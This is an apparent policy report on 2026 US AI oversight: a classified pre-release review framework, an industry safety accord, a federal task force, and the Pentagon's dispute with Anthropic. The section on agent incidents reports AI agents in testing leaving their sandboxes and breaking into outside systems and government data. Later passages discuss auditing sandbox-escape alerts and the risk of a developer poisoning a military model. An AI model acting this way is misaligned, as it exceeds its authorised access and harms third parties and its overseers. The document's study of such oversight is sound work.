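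| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July | National security; a cybersecurity statute; privilege |
| Draft of an executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Privilege |
| 28 messages to developers identifying trusted partners | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; a cybersecurity statute; commercial confidentiality |

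The best evidence of how the review works is the messages in which officials told developers which trusted partners they had cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government justified withholding these messages by saying that the partners' names came from confidential customer lists sent to ONCD. Developers therefore seem to have proposed partners from among their own customers, and officials seem to have approved some or all of them. The order had left this division of work open.

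The first message dates from five weeks before the framework, so officials were already clearing partners while still writing the rules. The dates overlap with the launches of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but the letter names no models or developers. It is unclear how officials could have called a model "covered" in June, when the agencies had until August to set the threshold. They may have applied the label later, when they compiled the index.

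The government identified only the draft order as a record dealing with the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft is dated three days after Trump cancelled the signing ceremony in May and includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law. The government may have had no other records to produce on this point, because a voluntary programme needs less legal authority than a licensing system.

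### GPT-6 Astra and the British testers

GPT-6 Astra was one of the first major models that could have gone through a full review under the finished framework. OpenAI began releasing it in stages on 3 September, thirty days after officials briefed the companies on 4 August. The timing would have been tight but possible, particularly if OpenAI, which had already commented on a draft, had started preparing early.

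Britain's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release, as its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee by letter in September. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes the letter but does not say when American officials received the model or whether they asked for changes.

Mint reports that ONCD asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them, a request first reported by Politico. A senior American official said "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". If that was true and OpenAI followed the policy, American testers saw Astra before the British did. But the official was speaking generally, and the policy may have been newer or less consistent than the official implied.

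The request fits the order's timetable, under which the government gets a model before the trusted partners do. In August, Axios reported that nobody outside the process knew whether foreign governments could be trusted partners. By late September, an allied government's testers apparently had to wait for the Americans to finish.

Anthropic seems to have complied. It did not give the institute its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of American organisations. enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, a fuller Greek account of the Politico report, adds that Anthropic was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible. This is the clearest sign since August that officials had some influence over who received a model, though it does not show that they asked Anthropic to change the model.

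The official said the policy was meant to let the government secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. That is a sensible use of early access. But Britain has one of the best-resourced government testing bodies in the world, so delaying its work could delay the discovery of problems that affect both countries.

### The four releases compared

Google has restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon since 30 September. A full review before that date would have had to start by 31 August, when the framework was a month old. Google had already commented on the draft framework and shown the government another model in July, so it knew how to take part. The limits on Argon do not establish that officials asked for them, because Google could have chosen them itself, as Anthropic did when it limited access to Mythos Preview in April.

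| Model | Access in 2026 | Reported government role | Effect on timing or safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Public on 9 June; suspended for about 18 days, then restored | Export controls, followed by work with Anthropic on security | Changed both |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Preview in late June; public on 9 July | Close work with OpenAI; reported instruction to stagger the release | Probably affected timing; no reported change to safeguards |
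| GPT-6 Astra | In stages from 3 September | British test before release; American role unclear | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted from 30 September | Not established | Not established |

The government clearly altered one of these launches and probably altered another. Both launches came before the framework, and in the clearer case officials used a binding power. There is no comparable evidence that the finished framework has delayed a model or made its developer add safeguards. Its effects are easier to see in decisions about early access, such as clearing partners.

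Officials have probably also learned from early access, since they had time with at least OpenAI's and Google's models before launch. The public does not know what they learned or whether they used it to protect government systems. A developer might also have quietly fixed a problem that testers reported, so an uneventful launch could follow either a useful review or one that found nothing.

### The dispute over secrecy

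Axios reported that the threshold was classified along with the benchmarks. The order does not classify the framework or require officials to publish it. In August the White House official told Axios that some material was unclassified, but that this did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

By October the government was claiming the national security exemption for the framework itself. Officials wrote that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that they could not reasonably separate out any part for release. The exemption applies only to properly classified information, so the claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark. The government may have classified all or part of the text after August, or the official may have been speaking imprecisely.

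The security case for secrecy is strongest with the tests and the threshold, because a developer that knew the exact limit could train a model to fall just below it. A list of trusted partners might help an attacker choose a target for stealing an unreleased model. The companies' customer lists are also commercially valuable, and developers might stop submitting them if competitors could read them.

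The second reason Mitchell's sources gave was that the framework was still evolving. Officials may want to correct mistakes without appearing to break published rules. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told an industry conference in September that he wanted "pathways" for protecting American systems with the best technology as quickly as possible. MeriTalk's *Cairncross* reports that he wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" applied uniformly across the industry. He was defending flexibility in general and did not address the secrecy, but flexible arrangements are easier to maintain when outsiders can't hold officials to a fixed text.

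Critics generally accepted that some details should stay secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told Mitchell there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, filed his own FOIA request and called final agency decisions "textbook public records". He also said ONCD and the other agencies had no executive privilege. The government later claimed several forms of privilege for the framework and the draft order, including one for presidential communications and one for advice given before a decision. The second would suit the draft order from May better than a framework the White House had described as complete.

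Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stronger federal rules, objected that the framework was meant to protect the public. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the group wrote in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote on X that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology. Representative Lori Trahan, who was sponsoring her own bill on frontier AI, called the decision disappointing.

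People who fear overregulation also wanted to see the text. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Semafor that the administration was creating, behind closed doors, a "de facto licensing regime" that might be more arbitrary than Biden's rules. In September more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. They wrote that the government had a "fundamental responsibility" to share the terms of the review (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). CBS News found that the White House had still not published the terms as of 10 September.

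Protect Democracy claims more broadly that the executive branch is "now choosing which companies can release their products". This overstates the power of the framework, which developers can decline to use. The claim is more accurate for Fable 5, whose return depended on the government. The group also argues that the administration should not expect blind trust because it has retaliated against AI companies before. Publishing the rules would let outsiders check officials' decisions against them, though it would not prevent favouritism.

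The two sides disagree more about the seven-page framework than about the tests. The leaked terms on access logs and secure storage reveal little about how to attack a computer system, and in May NIST published a summary of CAISI's testing agreements without revealing the test questions. The White House could probably publish a similar summary of the framework, describing who may take part, how long officials keep a model, how they choose partners and what happens if a developer disagrees with them. The unpublished text may contain sensitive details that would justify withholding particular passages, but such details are less likely to fill all seven pages.

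Without the general terms, outsiders cannot tell whether officials kept to the 30-day limit or treated competitors alike, and a company deciding whether to volunteer has trouble working out what it would be agreeing to. According to one article that Protect Democracy gave the court, the process could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance" before researchers or the public have any say.

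In the documents it had reviewed by 6 November, Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. In a FOIA case, a judge can read the disputed records in private and order the government to release any parts the exemptions do not protect.

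## The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. In this voluntary, one-page agreement, the companies promise to monitor their own models, hire outside auditors and have board members oversee the work. The Accord also covers training, whereas the 30-day review starts only when a model is nearly ready for its first outside users. Covering this earlier stage matters because some of the incidents that preceded the Accord happened during the companies' own tests.

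### The agent incidents and the calls to slow down

Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a computer environment isolated from outside systems. Between July and September 2026, developers disclosed several cases in which agents had entered outside systems without authorisation. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

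At the end of that month, Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the break-ins happened in misconfigured tests going back to April. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission and had tried to hack an Education Department website. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) includes Meta among the companies that disclosed incidents.

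In these cases the danger came from the agents' own actions, not from a malicious customer. Testing whether a model will help a hacker does not show whether it will break into a system while pursuing some other task.

Some company leaders wanted to slow AI development. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies and coordinating the speed of development across the industry and between governments. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) reported that Altman agreed and that Musk posted "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

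Trump refused to slow AI down. In mid-September, Axios quoted him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". On 26 September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, and on the day of the signing he vowed never to "stifle" AI. In December, the Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) reported that he still did not share the fear of losing control of AI and maintained that nobody could hold back its development.

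### What the companies signed

The document is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, though both had joined the 2023 commitments and Microsoft had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models. Anthropic signed even though the Pentagon had excluded it from defence work.

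"Super intelligence" in the accord's name simply means AI, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*, although researchers often use the term for a hypothetical system far more capable than people. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered federal agencies to adopt the term and to draft a legal definition within 60 days.

Each company promised to:

- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as the developer intends) during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
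- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
- have an independent external auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work;
- designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

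The accord's wording on hacking responds to the kind of incident that companies had disclosed over the summer. CAISI concentrates on the same three risk areas. Companies had already promised in 2023 to run internal and external tests for dangerous capabilities, so the accord mainly adds monitoring during training, an outside check on the controls, and a role for the board.

This arrangement resembles how a large company checks its accounts. Staff keep the books, internal auditors check them, an outside firm audits the results, and a committee of directors oversees the process. US law requires listed companies to have the outside audit and the committee, and the auditors must follow common standards. AI companies have no such standards yet. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the signatories had not accepted a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

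The companies also did not define an "independent" auditor, which might be one that does no other business with the company or just a separate firm. They did not specify how often the auditor would report, how much access it would have to unreleased models, or whether the government or the public would see its findings. They promised to fix problems, which could mean delaying a model, but none promised to delay one.

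The Accord covers companies "training and deploying frontier models" without defining a frontier model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) observes that relatively few companies train AI models but many more deploy them, and that it remains to be seen whether deployers will adopt the Accord. Open-weight models raise a different difficulty, because a developer can monitor such a model before publishing its weights but cannot see what most users do with their copies afterwards.

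Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and described it as self-policing, but no court will enforce it. This does not settle whether misleading the public about compliance could break consumer or securities law.

The companies' regular meetings carry a legal risk. Competitors can usually work together legally on safety standards, but an agreement to slow AI development could illegally restrict competition. Crowell & Moring reported that plaintiffs had already filed antitrust suits accusing developers of coordinating to "pace" AI. The signatories therefore have a reason besides Trump's opposition to avoid agreeing on a common speed.

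### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Its job is to coordinate federal efforts "to ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and to protect the interests of all Americans, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It is separate from the Justice Department's Super Intelligence Task Force.

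Clayton's three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* lists Vice President Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Treasury Secretary Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles among the members. David Sacks and former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part from outside the government. The force reports to Trump and Wiles.

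Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force had formally adopted its charter by 15 October. It has 120 days to write a report, which would be due on 12 February 2027 if the period began on 15 October. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the report will cover risks from AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of overregulation. Members will examine specific threats to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and water supplies.

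The force has no reported power to give companies orders. It will work with the Pentagon, the Justice Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the FTC, and recommend ways to improve the government's response to threats under existing law. Its leaders keep the powers of their own jobs, so Ferguson can still investigate companies for deceptive practices. Officials can extend the force's work beyond 120 days or hand its functions to an agency. The reported terms do not assign it CAISI's testing work or the 30-day review.

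Under the charter, members are to consider whether the law should require AI developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported on 16 October that the force had already told developers to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". If officials were still considering whether to make reporting compulsory, there was probably no general legal duty to back up that warning. But the export controls on Claude Fable 5 had given companies reason to take it seriously.

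Clayton's background is in finance and law rather than AI research. According to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, he spent more than two decades at a corporate law firm and chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020. He told the Wall Street Journal that he expected "mechanisms developed in dialogue" with the industry. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* reported that he cited how the SEC and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had worked out risk models with financial firms. Those regulators can inspect and penalise many of the firms they talk to, but no federal agency has comparable powers over AI developers.

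According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), Clayton might also allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. FINRA, a private organisation of this kind, writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them. Without similar legal backing, an AI organisation could expel a developer but could not stop it from releasing models.

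### The December timetable

Members of the force met the signatories on 3 December to set dates. SpaceX attended in place of xAI, its subsidiary. CNA (2026) carried a Reuters summary of the White House statement, and TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report, gave more detail on the planned controls. The last column of the table gives possible ways for someone outside the company to check each step.

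| Date | Step | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Ask who leads the team, whom that person reports to and what the team can do if it finds a problem |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Confirm the appointment with the auditor and ask for the terms, including access to models and records |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for internal controls, including those for cybersecurity and biosecurity | Read the plan and follow its later dates |
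| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Compare the standards if the companies publish them, or ask for a statement from the auditor |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | Ask for the members' names and the meeting date, and look for them in company filings |

The plan for controls is the easiest step to check because the companies agreed to announce it. To check the other steps, outsiders depend largely on what each company chooses to disclose. Many developers already have internal safety teams, as Crowell & Moring noted, so a company could meet the safety-team deadline by renaming an existing team. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent, Alphabet, are listed companies that usually describe their board committees in annual filings, which may appear months after the meeting.

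The companies made a firmer promise about the standards than about the boards. They "committed" to having minimum standards by the end of January, but said only that they "will aim" to have the committees meet by then. Companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, and at the meeting they stressed that the industry still needed standards for auditing such controls. An auditor may therefore have to start by judging a company against its own rules.

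The signatories plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which could help them agree on common standards. The reported terms include no date for completing a first audit and no penalty for missing a deadline.

### Auditing controls and testing models

An auditor under the Accord will assess a company's controls, while government testers at CAISI assess its model. If a company has software that alerts staff when an agent tries to leave its sandbox, an auditor could stage 100 escape attempts, count how many set off an alert and see how quickly staff responded. CAISI's testers would instead measure how far the model got in a hacking task. A company with a very dangerous model could therefore pass the audit if its controls worked.

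The auditor can work throughout training and after release, look at records of past incidents and interview staff, whereas government testers see a model for a limited time and may not learn how the company uses it internally. But the company chooses and presumably pays its auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to offend it. Government testers depend on the company for access but not for pay, and they can use classified information and compare competing developers' models.

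Under the Accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. If nobody thought to monitor an agent's connections to government websites, the agent could get through even with every existing control working as intended. A careful auditor would point out that gap, but the Accord's wording doesn't require auditors to look for missing controls.

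An internal team knows the systems best and can act fastest, but it works for the people who want to launch the model. Reporting to independent directors gives the team somewhere else to raise concerns. That protection is weaker where a founder has enough votes to replace the directors.

The government also needs to make some judgements itself because they concern the whole country. At the December meeting, officials and companies discussed AI developers' recent discoveries affecting encryption, the scrambling that keeps data private. They repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". An auditor hired to examine one company's controls would have no particular ability to judge that.

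### The case for self-regulation and the critics' reply

Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step" that should give people more confidence in the technology (post reproduced in The Western Journal, 2026, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*). Vance praised the administration's preference for working with companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Task force officials also want to manage risk mainly through industry. Clayton linked this approach to international competition, saying "The risk of not being first is high." He argued that falling behind would increase the risks from America's adversaries and that leading would make them easier to deal with.

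A more practical argument for self-regulation is that only the developer can watch a model continuously while training it, so even a strict regulator would need companies to have internal controls. The companies can also change their methods without waiting for Congress, as with CAISI's testing agreements.

Democratic critics doubted that the task force could provide lasting protection. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that it lacked a durable strategy authorised by Congress, and Representative Josh Gottheimer questioned whether it would produce concrete safeguards or serve as public relations. The same doubts apply to the Accord, because signatories can abandon their promises and it doesn't cover companies that never signed. Competition makes this worse, since a developer that delays a launch to fix a problem may lose customers to one that doesn't. Some industry leaders had asked for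 federal regulation, which would put their competitors under the same rules, but Trump ruled it out.

The incidents of 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic and OpenAI told the public what their agents had done, although no federal law aimed specifically at frontier developers required them to. But OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack, and Anthropic disclosed its breaches about three months after the earliest one. Better internal controls might have shortened those delays, but they would not help the public much if a company found a problem and kept it quiet. A duty to report incidents, which the Accord lacks, would address that problem.

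Some states have already legislated. Illinois requires safety audits, and California passed laws in 2026 that set up a process for validating AI auditors. This process addresses auditor independence, which the Accord leaves to each company.

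## The Pentagon's break with Anthropic

When Anthropic signed the Accord in September 2026, it had been in dispute with the Pentagon for about eight months. The company refused to let the military use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed any lawful use. Talks failed in February 2026. President Trump then told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and its contractors' work.

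### How Claude reached classified systems

Anthropic first reached military users largely through other companies. By November 2024 it had partnered with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power, and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the armed forces. Both already had federal security approval for their online services. Many military staff therefore used Claude inside Palantir's software rather than as a separate product.

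In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security agencies. In July the Pentagon awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million.

By early 2026 the military relied heavily on Claude. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reported that Anthropic had supplied the only AI system able to run in the Pentagon's classified cloud until shortly before the break. Staff liked Claude Gov because it was easy to use. The military also used Anthropic's models in its operations in Venezuela and Iran, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026).

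The Pentagon was already bringing in Anthropic's competitors. In December 2025 Hegseth launched GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military staff access to commercial AI, starting with Google's Gemini and later adding ChatGPT. In January he announced that the Pentagon would also use xAI's Grok, and criticised "woke AI", the target of Trump's July 2025 order. Semafor reported that he was referring to Anthropic.

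Anthropic and the administration already distrusted each other by the time of the contract talks. In September 2025 the company's usage policy for its models had caused friction over surveillance work at the FBI, the Secret Service and the immigration enforcement agency. A month later David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

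### From negotiation to designation

Anthropic's Dario Amodei negotiated for weeks with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael told reporters that Anthropic should "cross the Rubicon" and let the Pentagon decide how to use the technology.

In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic until Friday the 27th to accept its terms. Otherwise, Tom's Hardware reported, the company would lose its $200 million contract and might face a supply chain risk designation. In a public reply on 26 February, Amodei wrote that officials had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to force Anthropic to remove its safeguards.

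In that reply, *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the Pentagon's request. Anthropic also said the Pentagon's new contract language had "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, according to Fortune (2026). The two sides were evidently still exchanging drafts a day before the deadline. Michael publicly accused Amodei of having a "God complex", according to Lazarus (2026) in *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*.

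On 27 February, after the talks failed, Trump directed all federal agencies on social media to stop using Anthropic's technology, including civilian agencies that had no part in the argument about weapons. He gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth wrote the same day that he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and he barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

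The Pentagon formalized the designation in the first week of March. In a notice to Congress quoted by Bloomberg Government, Hegseth wrote that using Anthropic's products "presents a significant supply chain risk" and that the designation was "necessary to protect our national security". O'Brien and Toropin (2026) called the move unprecedented in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*. The government had normally reserved the label for firms with ties to foreign adversaries.

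Hegseth issued one designation under Section 3252 of the defence procurement statutes and another under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA). Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. A judge in California struck down the Section 3252 designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation in September.

### The uses in dispute

In his statement, Amodei gave different reasons for the two refusals. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely and automate selecting and engaging targets". He wrote that they might prove critical to national defence, and objected only that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on improving reliability, but it had not accepted.

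Amodei objected to mass domestic surveillance because he considered it incompatible with democratic values, however well the technology worked. He accepted that some of it might be legal, but said this was because the law had not kept up with AI. The government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life.

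The Pentagon promised to use Claude only lawfully but would not accept any further limits from Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The table applies the two positions to some possible uses.

| Possible use | Anthropic's terms | All lawful purposes |
|---|---|---|
| Analyse a foreign army's intercepted messages | Allowed | Allowed |
| Suggest targets for an officer to approve or reject | Allowed | Allowed |
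| Select and attack targets with no human involved | Refused | Allowed if lawful |
| Profile Americans in bulk from purchased records | Refused | Allowed if lawful |
| Spy on Americans in violation of US law | Refused | Refused |

The parties disagreed only about the third and fourth rows. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, reached a similar conclusion from emails between Amodei and Michael that a court released in the summer. The emails showed that the two men had been fighting over safeguards, not access to the model.

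Under the "all lawful purposes" terms, the military's freedom would grow or shrink with the law. The Pentagon has had an internal directive on autonomous weapons since 2012, but its leaders can rewrite it. Anthropic's limits, by contrast, would stay the same until the company agreed to change them. So the Pentagon had a reason to resist writing the limits into a contract, and Anthropic had a reason to insist on them, even if the Pentagon had no plans for either use.

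Anthropic's limits allowed a great deal of lethal work. In a June interview with Bloomberg, Amodei said the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International says the strike was an unlawful American attack that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei said that using Claude there would not have violated the company's limits. His answer also shows that a supplier may know little about classified uses of its product.

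### The case for all lawful purposes

The Pentagon argues that elected officials should decide how the country defends itself. Michael warned that no private company should be able to dictate the military's options. Voters who dislike a policy on weapons or surveillance can replace the president and members of Congress, but not Anthropic's management. If a company supplies the only model in a classified system, its refusal of a lawful use can set a defence policy that no elected body adopted. A later supplier with different values might refuse something else, such as work on nuclear deterrence.

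Amodei accepted part of this argument. He wrote that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. But a general limit agreed in advance can rule out more operations than an objection to a single one.

The Pentagon also had an operational argument, mainly about the model's behaviour. Fortune (2026) explained that Anthropic put its limits both in its contract terms and in safeguards built into Claude. If a commander broke a contract term, lawyers could argue about it afterwards, but a safeguard takes effect immediately because the model refuses the request. Suppose a ship's crew used a model to coordinate its defence against a swarm of drones arriving too quickly for an officer to approve every shot. If the model treated this as a fully autonomous weapon and stopped, the crew might have only seconds to find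 another way to respond.

Hegseth argued that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael had made the same point in a podcast. The military plans to give swarms of drones and underwater vehicles more autonomy because rivals such as China could do so, and he said he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for that work. SecurityWeek quotes him as wanting someone "who's not going to wig out in the middle".

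This argument is stronger because the boundary between partial and full autonomy is unclear. An officer might approve a whole mission, an area to patrol or each individual shot. People can reasonably disagree about which of these keeps a human "in the loop", so a commander would want to know the supplier's interpretation before a battle.

Testing could solve part of the problem. The Pentagon could check before deployment whether a model refuses the tasks it needs, and choose a different one if it does. Tests would miss some unexpected refusals, as they would some failures of other kinds. Michael and Amodei were both concerned about failure in combat. Michael feared that a model would stop when it should continue, while Amodei objected that an unreliable model might attack the wrong people.

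In the same period Michael raised a more serious possibility, that a rogue developer could "poison the model" to make it useless to the military. This would be sabotage, a different accusation from refusing a contract term. The concern is reasonable for any company that trains a model the military depends on, including the companies that replaced Anthropic. Jain (2026) reported in *Pentagon CTO Calls Anthropic’s Mythos A ‘National Security Moment,’ Strikes AI Deals* that by May Michael was also saying it was irresponsible to rely on a single partner. That is a good reason to have several suppliers, but a weaker one for excluding any of them.

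### The case for the supplier's limits

Amodei wrote that it was the Pentagon's "prerogative to select contractors most aligned with their vision", and he offered to help with a smooth transition if it chose someone else. On this view, a company may decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, but it has no veto over military policy, because the buyer may go elsewhere.

The safety argument is strongest for weapons. A developer has seen its model make mistakes in many settings and may know more than the buyer about how it fails. If the developer believes the model will misidentify targets, selling it for that purpose puts soldiers and civilians at risk. The Pentagon might answer that it has more experience testing weapons than any AI company, and that whether a model is reliable enough is a military judgement that depends on the alternatives. A model that makes some errors could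 still be better than a slow human response to an incoming missile. The joint research Amodei said he had offered might have narrowed this disagreement.

The argument about surveillance is harder to settle with evidence. Michael's side could say that if the law on purchased data is out of date, Congress should change it, not a company through its terms of service. But Anthropic's refusal did not change anyone's legal powers. The government could still buy the data and look for another company to analyse it.

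The Pentagon had other suppliers by January 2026, with agreements with Google, OpenAI and xAI for GenAI.mil. Amodei also said that, to his knowledge, the two exceptions had not held back the military's use of Claude, and that Anthropic's contracts had never included either use. If so, the Pentagon was asking for something new, and it could have ended the contract when Anthropic refused.

Cancelling the contract would not have removed Claude from the software that contractors such as Palantir supplied to the Pentagon. The Pentagon could have dealt with those products by writing a condition into its contracts with the suppliers. That would probably have been slower than a designation, but it would not have required the government to call an American company a national security risk.

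Amodei also argued that the threats were "inherently contradictory", because one treated Anthropic as a danger and another treated Claude as essential. The Pentagon could reply that a supplier is most dangerous when it might withhold an essential product. That explains why officials worried about Anthropic, but not how they could remove Claude as a risk and also compel the company to provide it, so the two measures made sense only as alternatives.

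### What the rival developers accepted

OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon soon after Trump's announcement, hours before the United States went to war with Iran. Early accounts described the deal as lacking the constraints that Anthropic had sought. However, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published national security principles on 8 July that describe the limits in its Pentagon contracts. They bar the use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, "to direct autonomous weapons systems" or for "high-stakes automated decisions".

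If that description is accurate, OpenAI obtained limits on both of the uses that Anthropic refused, plus a third. The Pentagon's willingness to accept them would weaken its argument that such limits make a supplier unacceptable. There are several possible explanations:

- OpenAI's wording may leave the military more room. A ban on using a model to "direct" a weapon might allow it to process sensor data for one.
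- The contract may tie the bans to existing law and Pentagon policy, so that the military gave up nothing it was otherwise free to do.
- OpenAI may have added the limits between February and July.
- Officials may have been readier to trust OpenAI with similar terms, either because of how it negotiated or because they disliked Anthropic.

OpenAI also described its role more modestly, saying in its principles that companies like itself should "help inform those decisions, not make them alone". It supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI. Amodei had likewise acknowledged the Pentagon's authority over military decisions, so the difference may be partly in tone. A short description of a contract is not enough to show which company's terms are stricter in practice.

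The terms for Google and xAI are less clear. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". If it kept to that rule, both companies accepted the principle that Anthropic rejected, though they might still have negotiated exceptions. On 26 February, more than 100 Google employees wrote to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, asking for limits like Anthropic's on the military's use of Gemini. The letter suggests they did not think Google's terms already contained such limits. It is not known whether Google or xAI later obtained limits on either use.

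The Pentagon continued to add suppliers. On 1 May it announced AI deals with companies including Nvidia and SpaceX, Jain reported. The deals gave it more choice than a few months earlier, when Claude was the only AI model in the classified cloud.

### Removing Claude

The military kept using Claude while it looked for replacements. During the war with Iran, AI was helping personnel identify possible targets at a rapid pace, according to Fortune. Critics could reasonably ask why officials kept using a tool in a war if they believed it might fail or be sabotaged. The Pentagon could reasonably answer that removing a working system mid-war carried its own risks, and that Trump had allowed six months for that reason. The continued use suggests that officials thought the danger was tolerable for a while and had no equally good substitute ready.

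In June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems (Tech Times, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*, 2026). By 10 September, Michael had confirmed that 90% of the classified AI workload had left Anthropic (Constantin, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, 2026). The next day, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials expected to move the rest within weeks.

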